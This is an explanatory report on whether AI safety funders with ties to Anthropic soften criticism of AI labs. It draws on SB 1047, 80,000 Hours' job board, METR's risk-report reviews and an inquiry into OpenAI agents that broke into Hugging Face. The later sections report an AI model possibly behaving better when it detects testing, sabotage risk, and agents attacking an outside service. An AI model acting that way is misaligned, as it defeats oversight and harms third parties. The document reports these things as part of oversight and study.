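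By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, plainly doesn't need Open Philanthropy's money. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million, almost twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in total by the time of the 2025 overview. The donation may have been worth less by the time FLI could sell it. MIRI also received cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, of $15.6 million and $4 million, though it has had Open Philanthropy grants as well. Both groups owe some of their independence to a cryptocurrency boom, so other groups can't easily fund themselves the same way.

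Anyone citing PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, or The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, as an unfunded group should first check its accounts and ask about indirect grants, since a group can receive the funder's money through another fund. People tend to infer from the two groups' outspokenness that they take none of the money, but that reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out whether the money makes groups less outspoken.

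### Other donors who invested in Anthropic

Having several donors does less for a safety group's independence if they all have ties to the same company. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz bought his shares. Anthropic's announcement also named the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. Schmidt and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the Center is now called Macroscopic and expects to give up to $100 million this year.

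Four of the philanthropic funders in the digest trace back to investors in the same Anthropic funding round. Together, these funders gave about $475 million in 2025, or 86% of the total. Some of these investors may no longer own shares, and Moskovitz and Tuna have given theirs away. But a group that wanted to replace Coefficient Giving's money in 2025 could approach few large donors who had never invested in Anthropic. Even METR's varied list of funding sources includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by SFF.

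Tallinn has said he hesitated to invest in Anthropic because he might seem to approve of it. He went ahead partly because he thought the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and he still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He describes his approach roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. One critic replied that the investment could make it socially harder for Tallinn to criticize Anthropic later.

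His grant priorities include measures that AI companies might well dislike, such as speed limits on AI development, liability laws and an off-switch. This suggests that an investor may be willing to fund policies that would hurt his investment. It's weaker evidence that he would fund an attack on Anthropic in particular.

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, put $500 million into Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022, in return for non-voting shares. Between February and August that year, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects. For a few months, one of the field's largest donors was also Anthropic's largest outside investor. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many groups had to return grants made after 11 August. Groups that had accepted its money to depend less on Open Philanthropy had replaced a steady donor with one that could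 take its grants back.

### The money from Anthropic's listing

Much larger sums may now come from Anthropic and its employees. Pollard put the founders' non-binding pledges at $112 billion. Anthropic also plans a Public Benefit Fund with 846.8 million shares, which Lichtenberg put at about 5% of the company. At $83 a share, the fund would be worth about $70 billion.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) explains that the fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. It can give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, and Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Outside safety groups may get little of this money. Anthropic says its own safety research will mostly stay inside the company, and its example of what the fund might pay for was help with AI's effects on jobs.

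Anthropic's staff are also donating, and a scheme for early employees added three shares to the donation for every one they gave. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. The two proxies in Anthropic's filing probably cover these shares, so neither charity involved is likely to be the unnamed nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's stake.

Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year covers all this and the OpenAI Foundation. It starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the two companies' listings to create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion. At the 5% minimum for private foundations, they would give away $18.5 billion, but donor-advised funds and company-owned funds don't face that minimum. Both figures cover giving to all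 causes, from vaccines to animal welfare.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much money would reach AI safety by taking the wealth of the founders and the OpenAI Foundation, then reducing it for shares they can't yet sell, how quickly they give and how much goes to other causes. In the middle scenario, $6.84 billion a year is available for AI safety from 2028, with 54% of it from Anthropic's founders. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. Some of the model's assumptions already look too low. For example, it assumes the field can use only $0.92 billion in 2028, but Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026 (though Chuzeville defines AI safety more strictly).

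If the middle scenario came true and Coefficient Giving stayed at $1 billion, its share of the combined funding would fall to about 13%. Even if the founders gave only a tenth of what the model predicts, they would provide roughly $370 million a year, slightly more than Longview's expected total for 2026. The new money could therefore make safety groups less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

But the founders' money would also tie safety groups much more directly to Anthropic, because it would come from the people whose decisions the groups were supposed to judge. The founders could also stop giving. A critic of Anthropic would probably be better off with one large donor who no longer owns its shares than with seven who founded the company.

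The new money may still go through Coefficient Giving, which Smith describes as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects to be one of the two main channels for it. If so, Coefficient Giving's share of safety funding could stay high while more of its budget came from Anthropic's founders and staff. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he had no idea how much would come from the company's many individual donors. His denial is fair while Moskovitz and Tuna still provide most of the budget, but it would be much harder to defend if Anthropic's founders provided half.

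Passing the money through Coefficient Giving could still be better than having the founders choose grantees themselves. If the founders gave up their shares permanently and had no say over grants, critics would have less to fear from them. The fund managers would also need to sell the shares. Otherwise, Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the money for examining AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies. Good Ventures' spending shows that budgets needn't follow share prices closely from year to year, but they can collapse if a donor's wealth disappears, as happened with FTX.

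Having rival funders can also give a safety group some independence. A group with money from both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders could annoy one of them without risking the other's money. This would help least with criticism of both companies, such as the argument that neither should be building more powerful models at all.

The change could be awkward for groups that want to stay independent of the companies, such as METR. METR's rule bars it from accepting gifts from the founders while they work at Anthropic, and the Public Benefit Fund is company money. METR may have to rely more on older donors such as Coefficient Giving while groups that are less careful about their funding grow quickly. Its ban also covers donations made at the direction of lab employees, so if those employees start giving through Coefficient Giving, METR will have to decide whether it can accept that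 money.

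## How funding could soften criticism without anyone asking for it

A safety group that gets most of its income from one funder has an obvious reason to care what that funder thinks. That doesn't prove it says less about OpenAI or Anthropic as a result. Money could lead to silence in at least four ways:

- The funder attaches conditions to a grant.
- The grantee guesses what the funder would dislike and avoids saying it.
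- The funder chooses people who were never going to say anything very harsh.
- Researchers hope to work for a lab or for the funder one day, and don't want to spoil their chances.

Only the conditions require anyone at the funder to ask for anything.

### Conditions on grants

A condition would be the easiest of these to prove, because it would probably appear in a grant agreement or an email, which a grantee could leak. No agreement or email restricting criticism of OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have come out, and even the funder's harshest critics don't claim there is one. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, complained in 2024 about what a grantee had to be like to keep Open Philanthropy's support. But he wrote that it would "never ask you to fit these constraints directly". He expected groups that didn't infer the constraints and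 adapt to get less and less money.

Funders can also apply pressure in conversation. Another participant in the same discussion reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the risks of AI plainly to policymakers, but didn't name the projects. The participant expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm, and accepted that this may sometimes have been right. They also thought the blocking had become less severe. This account is the closest thing to first-hand testimony of direct pressure. It concerns warnings about AI in general, though it's hard to explain the danger plainly without mentioning the companies building the technology.

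Habryka also had the impression that FAR.AI was unhappy because Open Philanthropy kept pushing it towards recruiting and training people, and away from research that FAR.AI thought was more important. That would be interference with a grantee's work, but his account is second-hand and doesn't involve criticism of a lab.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

The best documented case of the donors' preferences reshaping the field began in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said it had expanded quickly into more areas than it could handle well, and wanted to concentrate on work its leaders felt more committed to. It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and was not a judgment on the value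 of the grantees' work.

Alexander Berger apologised to the affected grantees and gave one example of work Good Ventures wouldn't support, research on whether digital minds could matter morally. He also called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Readers asked for a full list and, when none appeared, began compiling one. Their list included work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Habryka added several projects from the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and worried about AI earlier than most people.

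The 5% figure probably understates the effect. According to Habryka, the decision worked like a blacklist, so a group that did any work in one of these areas could lose funding for its other work too. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this, with occasional exceptions when the work was a small part of what a group did. Moskovitz didn't deny it, but replied that he had tried to make finer distinctions and couldn't predict well enough which grants he would later regret, so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed".

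Moskovitz spent hours answering critics in the comments. He has since deleted his forum account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, according to the page for *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview with Habryka. At first he accepted Habryka's suggestion that he was worried about reputation and about "weird" projects that caused him other problems. He later withdrew his agreement because readers took him to mean only bad publicity. He said he was also short of time, energy and political influence, and felt responsible for whatever his money paid for. His example was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Many people in the city still blamed him for it, although he hadn't voted for the man.

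In the podcast, Habryka dates the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024. He argues that a project had to carry *obviously* little risk to Moskovitz's reputation, not just little risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the episode "pretty one sided", and Habryka was also unhappy about that. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one, which the hosts read at the end.

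Habryka isn't neutral about Open Philanthropy. Lightcone lost funding, he says Open Philanthropy repeatedly discouraged his work on other ways to distribute grants, and he thinks its grants do more harm than good overall. But he had dealt with its staff for years, and Moskovitz's own comments support a good part of his account. Moskovitz did want to reduce his exposure, and he wrote that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement.

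The episode also changes how we should read the funder's figure that over 99.5% of the grants staff conditionally approve go on to receive money. If staff already know that Good Ventures won't pay for a certain kind of work, they have little reason to approve a grant for it, and the figure counts only grants that staff approved. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the donors have little influence over what gets funded.

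Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser, who ran the policy grants, responded on 14 November 2024 to what he considered a growing number of misconceptions. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he wrote that nearly all the US policy work his team funded dealt with both parties, and that the team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several donors. When a reader noticed that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of those donors, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. He thought the shortage was of good projects, not money.

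Habryka replied that the other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the 95%. He made a good point that a group could lose Good Ventures' support without losing all its funding, since his colleagues had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had dropped. But the restriction became public only after someone asked a pointed question, and a conservative group deciding whether to start work on AI would have wanted to know about it.

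Good Ventures later relaxed some of this. According to an update dated 1 October 2025, it was open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### Was criticism of the labs among the reasons?

The withdrawal was apparently not a response to criticism of OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither Good Ventures nor Moskovitz mentioned such criticism as a reason, and most of the areas on the readers' list, such as shrimp welfare, have no connection with either company.

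Habryka, who had little reason to spare the donors, didn't make this charge either. He attributed the political restrictions to Moskovitz's support for the Democratic Party and said he didn't think a conflict of interest was behind them. He did think Open Philanthropy had once been far too worried about criticism of the labs but had become more reasonable. In his view, grantees could now criticise OpenAI freely, because after Altman's firing Open Philanthropy had no relationship with the company left to protect. He called criticism of Anthropic "slightly risky", mainly for anyone who said outright that the company was harmful or should stop. He expected criticism mixed with praise to cause no trouble.

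The difference he reported is what we'd expect if the donors' investment in Anthropic mattered. But this was his impression of the mood, and he didn't describe anyone losing a grant for attacking Anthropic. He was more worried about what would happen to a grantee who publicly criticised Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

Muehlhauser's post, by contrast, encouraged criticism. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He said that several grantees already did so regularly, but he thought it happened "too infrequently". When some readers doubted that it was common, he posted about thirty examples from staff and grantees that a colleague had collected. A reader questioned whether one of the people listed, a journalist, had any link to the funder. The colleague then found that the list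 wrongly included two journalists from a publication the funder had never supported. Berger was also fairly direct about the labs in 2026, saying that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", according to The Next Web.

Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy welcomes criticism, as a funder accused of silencing people would, but he said it in public, where any grantee he later punished could quote him. Since there is also no known victim, it is fairly unlikely that Open Philanthropy had a policy against criticising the labs. But the 2024 withdrawal shows that two donors could reshape parts of the field with one decision, without fully explaining it. A grantee who had watched this happen might reasonably wonder what else could lose a group its funding.

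### Guessing what the funder wants

Suppose a group has a $2 million grant coming up for renewal, and its director thinks a harsh report on Anthropic carries a 5% risk of losing it. The expected cost of publishing is $100,000. Toning the report down has almost no downside for the group, so the director does that. The true risk may be zero, and the grantmaker may even want such a report, but the director will never find out because the harsh version is never published.

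This is how grantees can censor themselves even when the funder would welcome criticism. The calculation depends on what the director believes about the funder, and false beliefs are more likely when the funder explains less. Muehlhauser wrote that applicants can't infer the reason for a rejection from the rejection itself, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. That may well be true, but an applicant who gets no reason can only guess. Moskovitz chose to explain less because he felt that every explanation gave critics something new to attack. It's easy to sympathise with him after reading the comments, but his choice makes the guessing worse.

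The person who built up CAIP, a group that took AI safety proposals to Congress, made a related complaint about the whole field. CAIP never learned what donors expected it to achieve with about $2 million, such as how many meetings with congressional officials or how many changes to bills. The same person had previously helped run competitions for homelessness grants, where every applicant could see the scoring rules beforehand and the scores afterwards. None of the main AI safety funders seemed to work like this. Judges can manipulate a scoring system too, but a rejected critic can at least check the scores against the rules. Without such a system, a group that criticizes a lab and then loses its grant can't tell whether the criticism was a reason, and neither can other groups.

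Even harmless advice can sound like an instruction when it comes from a funder. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Sam Anschell, a senior program associate at Coefficient Giving, published suggestions in February 2026 for groups that might benefit from Anthropic employees' donations. He urged them to expect more media attention and to start investing in "high-integrity conduct". The advice is sensible and leaves room for honest attacks on Anthropic, but a nervous director might still take it as advice to stay out of public fights.

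Self-censorship leaves little evidence, so we mostly have to rely on what people say about it. The most striking statement came from Moskovitz. After Habryka described how people at Open Philanthropy felt about the withdrawal, Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. But he was relying on Habryka's description, and they were discussing Open Philanthropy's staff, not grantees who wanted to criticise Anthropic.

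The testimony about Anthropic is much weaker. In a later discussion of the company's history, a newcomer to AI safety said they had heard "a few people", whom they didn't name, complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to argue publicly for safety policies because of worries about the effect on Anthropic. Someone who shared the concern asked whether anybody had a specific experience of this, which suggests that even people who believed the story had few examples. Habryka had also heard private stories about groups that couldn't get money for right-of-centre work, but he didn't feel comfortable identifying the groups.

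Some grantees have described the opposite experience. Anders Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. Open Philanthropy became its most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg wrote that this generous and unrestricted money left the institute "free to expand our research" in whatever ways its members thought would do the most good.

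Sandberg's statement deserves as much weight as Habryka's. Both are named sources who worked for groups that had received large sums, and neither was protecting a current grant when he spoke. Former grantees are generally better witnesses, because a current grantee who feels pressure has a reason to keep quiet about it, and one who denies feeling any may be trying to please the funder. Sandberg and Habryka may both be right, since Sandberg was describing grants from years before the change that Habryka complains about. But Sandberg was writing about freedom to choose research topics, so we can't tell from his statement what would have happened if the institute had criticized a lab.

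One example suggests that a grant may influence critics less than belonging to the funder's social circle does. The policy commenter who complained about blocked efforts also thought that Open Philanthropy's circle put too much emphasis on checking with others before saying anything. The commenter suspected that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk would never have appeared if its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been deep inside that circle, because he would first have had to write ten-page documents defending the idea. The Center had received a large grant that April, which evidently didn't prevent the statement.

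### Choosing people who were already moderate

Suppose a field has 100 groups, of which 40 are harsh about the labs and 60 are mild. The funder supports half of the mild groups and a quarter of the harsh ones.

| | Harsh groups | Mild groups | Share that are harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| With a grant | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Without a grant | 30 | 30 | 50% |

Every group is saying what it said before, but the field as a whole becomes milder over time because groups with grants can hire more people and publish more, while some of the others close. Someone who compared the groups would find that those without a grant were twice as likely to be harsh, and might wrongly conclude that the funder was silencing people.

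This selection effect is probably stronger than self-censorship, because it doesn't require anyone to be afraid or change their mind. Grantees can honestly say that they have never felt any pressure. A promise that they may speak freely could help a frightened director, but it doesn't reduce the selection effect, because grantees chosen this way were already saying what they thought. The funder doesn't need to care about protecting a lab, either. A preference for careful people with relevant experience could be enough, if such people also tend to be more polite about Anthropic.

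Open Philanthropy had preferences that might work this way. Muehlhauser wrote that most of its money for work on AI risk had gone to developing talent and to basic research, and less to groups pushing for specific measures. He gave a reasonable explanation, that nobody yet knew which risks were the worst or what would reduce them. But a group that trains researchers has fewer occasions to attack a company than a group that campaigns. The person who built CAIP counted three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, and about four academic types for every advocate among the people who decide on grants. Advocates have an interest in more funding for advocacy, but grantmakers with academic backgrounds may still favor research, because people tend to see the merits of work that resembles their own.

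Habryka thought that people were filtered as well as subjects. In his view, getting a grant for work on the long-term future required showing "good judgement" in public and being unlikely to say anything weird or controversial. He listed more than a dozen founders and early thinkers of AI safety and the rationalist community who he thought could no longer get money for the work they cared about most.

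In 2024 his best guess, though he was quite uncertain, was that Redwood Research couldn't get a grant if it tried. Since then the funder has given Redwood more than $100 million. Redwood does technical research rather than campaigning, so this doesn't rule out a filter against loud critics of the labs. But it suggests that he was too pessimistic, or that his view soon went out of date.

Muehlhauser replied that the funder had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. This is good evidence that the funder didn't apply a simple loyalty test. It's less relevant to criticism of the labs, since someone who doesn't believe in the danger is unlikely to attack Anthropic for creating it.

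The evidence that would settle the matter is in the funder's files. If rejected applicants had been harsher about the labs than successful ones of similar quality, that would be a selection effect, and staff notes might explain it. Outsiders can only look at patterns. In early 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested testing whether Anthropic's wealth was distorting the field by checking whether funding for groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grows more slowly than average over five years. The same test would be worth applying to Coefficient Giving's grants. Slower growth would be some evidence of distortion, but such groups might also grow slowly because they are new or badly run, or because they have less use for expensive computing.

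### Hoping for a job

A researcher with no grant may still want to work at Anthropic in two years. During the 2024 argument about Open Philanthropy, a safety researcher at a lab pointed out that many of the field's early figures no longer needed the funder's money because they had jobs at labs or in government. This researcher thought that most of the remaining safety work involved working directly with AI models and was mostly happening at the labs. Another participant disagreed and thought people could do a lot from outside with publicly available models. But if many young researchers share the lab researcher's view, they will expect to apply to one of a few companies eventually, and may not want their name on an article that calls one of those companies reckless.

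The funder and its grantees are the other large employers, and they belong to the same social world. Around 2023, a forum commenter who had spent time in Berkeley, where much of the field lives, described researchers and grantmakers who shared friends and offices and sometimes dated each other. In a community like that, it's hard to tell whether someone held back criticism to protect their career or to avoid social awkwardness.

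Self-censorship by people who hope to work at a lab is easier to study than fear about grants, because job moves are public. One could compare what people published about a lab in the year before they joined it with what they had published earlier, and with what similar people who never applied wrote. But people who are warming to a company are more likely to apply and to be hired, so their tone would soften before the move even if they never held anything back.

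First-hand testimony is scarce here too. One forum writer kept away from Anthropic partly to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech". The writer was worried about their opinions changing rather than about self-censorship, and someone whose opinions have changed has no criticism to withhold. Carlsmith's case points the other way, since he published his doubts about Anthropic as he was joining it. But he already had the job, and an applicant still waiting for an interview is in a weaker position.

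If this kind of caution is common, finding a new donor won't end it. METR takes no money from the labs or their employees, but its researchers have skills the labs want and are free to apply for jobs there.

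## What funded and unfunded groups have said about the two companies

If fear of losing a grant or a job makes people less critical of OpenAI and Anthropic, their publications should show it. But their publications would look much the same if the funder had chosen groups that were already less critical.

### Comparisons that could catch softening

In a hypothetical case, a group called Alder gets a grant and a group called Birch never does. In the year after the grant, Alder publishes 4 criticisms of Anthropic and Birch publishes 10. At least three different histories could lead to those numbers.

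| What happened | Alder, before and after its grant | Birch, in the same years | Alder's change minus Birch's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder picked a mild group | 4, then 4 | 10, then 10 | 0 |
| The grant softened Alder | 10, then 4 | 10, then 10 | −6 |
| Anthropic gave everyone less to criticise | 10, then 4 | 16, then 10 | 0 |

Figures from the year after the grant show a gap of six in every case, so they can't distinguish the cases. Alder's figures alone can't separate the grant's effect from that of an improvement at Anthropic. The best evidence would therefore compare a group before and after its grant with an unfunded group over the same period. Even this comparison can miss an effect, because a group that wants a grant may start criticizing less a year before it applies, which would lower its "before" figure.

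It also helps to compare what the same group says about OpenAI and about Anthropic, because the donors had shares in Anthropic and had fallen out with OpenAI. When funded and unfunded groups react differently to the same event, the difference can't be due to the company's conduct.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of this kind. The closest thing is a list of about thirty critical statements that Muehlhauser posted in 2024, but it included no unfunded groups for comparison, and it came from the side accused of silencing people. The cases below are reasonably well documented, but a different selection might leave a different impression.

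A count of criticisms would also need to separate them by kind. A technical finding, such as a flaw in a company's safety test, can be useful to the company, which may even have asked for it. A policy demand, such as a binding law, would burden the company if met, and a call to stop developing AI threatens its whole business. A group could therefore publish many technical findings without making the criticisms the companies would mind most.

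### SB 1047

Many groups had to take a position on California's SB 1047 in the same few months of 2024, which makes it a good case for comparing them. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the risks before using or releasing them. It would have prohibited a model's use only if there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

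The California State Assembly's analysis lists three sponsors (in California, outside groups that help to write and promote a bill): Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a grantee, but the two are separate organisations.

OpenAI opposed the bill. The Decoder reported that the company wanted the federal government to handle the matter and warned that the law could drive companies out of California. In July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. They adopted many of its suggestions and left out many others. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

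The sponsors of SB 1047, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded politely to its veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" and mentioned that Anthropic had found the bill good on balance.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was much angrier. Its executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* that the lobbying showed that the companies "believe they should play by their own rules and be accountable to no one". FLI took some fairly small Open Philanthropy grants in its early years but has hardly needed the funder since its cryptocurrency windfall in 2021.

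The Action Fund, which is linked to a grantee, was milder about the veto, but it also had a different job. A bill's sponsor has to win over legislators and will probably need them again for the next bill. The Action Fund had used the same tone before the veto, when it still had votes to win. Its lawyer Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described the bill as "light-touch" and credited the changes to "productive conversations" with industry and others.

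The Action Fund had spent months promoting a binding law that OpenAI opposed outright and Anthropic at first wouldn't support. That was a much bigger threat to the companies than an angry press release after the bill was dead. Good Ventures was already funding the Center by mid-2023, so the money evidently didn't stop the Center's political arm from promoting the law a year later. Knowing how the funder treated the Center's next big request would tell us more.

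Anthropic got many of the amendments it wanted, which could look suspicious. But the legislators decided on those changes, and sponsors normally bargain with any company that might be persuaded. The concessions also did little to persuade OpenAI.

California's next bill on frontier AI, SB 53 in 2025, is a less useful test of independence because its supporters included both AI safety groups and Anthropic, according to the California State Assembly. A safety group that supported the bill may be independent, but its support doesn't show that.

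### 80,000 Hours and jobs at the labs

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, left the company. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. This was awkward for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group funded by Open Philanthropy, because its job board advertised vacancies at OpenAI.

That July a member of the team that runs LessWrong urged 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board altogether. The job board's manager replied that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and now listed only OpenAI jobs that were directly about safety or security. It would keep listing those jobs because it still thought people could do important work in them and didn't regard a listing as an endorsement.

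This was fairly blunt criticism of a frontier lab from a grantee, and 80,000 Hours acted on it. It was closest to a partial boycott and doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of criticism. The LessWrong team member wanted a full boycott. However, the LessWrong team isn't a clear example of an unfunded group, because its parent, Lightcone, is a former grantee that lost its funding.

80,000 Hours kept recommending that talented engineers join Anthropic. A later critic found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's shift from internal research towards commercial work for Amazon and the military. The grantee cut back on recommending OpenAI but not Anthropic, which is what we'd expect if it wanted to stay on good terms with donors who owned part of Anthropic.

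But the departures were from OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours tightened its listings soon after the news, which suggests it was reacting to it. It also exists to move people into jobs where they might reduce the risk, so it would naturally be reluctant to rule out a big employer. A fairer test would need a comparable scandal at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was arguably one. If 80,000 Hours was only reacting to events in 2024, it should have at least considered the same restrictions on Anthropic's vacancies.

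### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has published detailed assessments of both companies, so its work is the best basis for comparing how one group treats each of them. Its tie to Open Philanthropy is loose, so if the funder's money makes any groups less critical, METR should be among the least affected.

METR (2025) first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR warned that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that a company determined to game such a review probably could.

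In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It worried that the model might detect when Anthropic was testing it and behave better, which would make the tests less informative. METR had also found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

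METR's harshest verdict came that May, on an Anthropic report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

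METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR reviewed both versions but recommended that people read its review of the original, which suggests it wasn't trying to spare Anthropic embarrassment.

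METR had less freedom with OpenAI. In October 2025, it published its review of how OpenAI had checked whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to make it dangerous (METR, 2025). METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage that compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. METR removed the passage, explained this in a footnote and wrote that its conclusions hadn't changed.

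The review was mostly favourable. METR had made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous. OpenAI said it had such criteria internally but didn't share them, and METR wrote that it hoped OpenAI would share them in future.

METR's plainest rebuke was of Anthropic, while it only expressed a hope about OpenAI, the reverse of what we'd expect if it were protecting the donors' investment. But the two companies had asked for different things. Anthropic gave METR an argument to judge, along with unpublished material. OpenAI wanted suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and didn't ask whether it should release the model. A company that shows an auditor more will often get more criticism, even if it is no worse.

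These findings are all technical. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* attacks Anthropic's leaders much more broadly. It argues that investors have too much influence over Anthropic's governance and that outsiders cannot see how the company would ever decide to stop building larger models. It also reports that Anthropic hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI got into trouble for a similar practice.

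Anthropic can't answer that kind of charge by running a bigger survey. METR's reviews don't address it either, because they are meant to assess whether the evidence supports a conclusion about risk, not whether Anthropic's leaders can be trusted.

### Redwood and the inquiry into OpenAI's agents

Redwood Research is a much better example of a dependent group. Stan reported in September 2026 that it was operating on a $36 million grant from the funder. Redwood had just taken part in the most prominent outside inquiry into a frontier lab so far, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

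Redwood played a small part in the investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI let them return twice because the first data was inadequate.

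OpenAI asked for the inquiry, and its agreement with the investigators kept the scope narrow. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to examine only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between 7 and 13 July. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, the questions on which OpenAI had most to lose. As a result, the criticism of OpenAI's monitoring came from OpenAI, which admitted in its own report that it could have responded to some early signals sooner.

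OpenAI could also remove material before publication. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

Neither group took payment from OpenAI, though METR estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models at the company's expense. This covered the analysis, not salaries, but the inquiry couldn't have happened in the same way without it.

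In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) openly set out these limits, thanked OpenAI for its help and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent for independent investigation". One forum commenter was glad that OpenAI had allowed the inquiry at all but thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another wouldn't call it independent, since OpenAI could remove content and decide whether to invite anyone back. This commenter thought the investigators had done a great job and blamed OpenAI for the bad terms.

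The friendly tone is hard to attribute to the funder. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders, so a grantee who wanted to please him would, if anything, have been harder on the company. The investigators had a good reason to stay on civil terms with OpenAI, because they will want access again after the next incident. They may also have been pleased to get access, since no frontier lab had to give it to them.

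Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead the funder's AI grantmaking, was one of METR's two investigators. Her husband is Christiano, who announced in September, after the report was out, that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It isn't public when he and OpenAI began talking. There is no sign that this connection affected the findings, but it is relevant to judging how independent the inquiry was.

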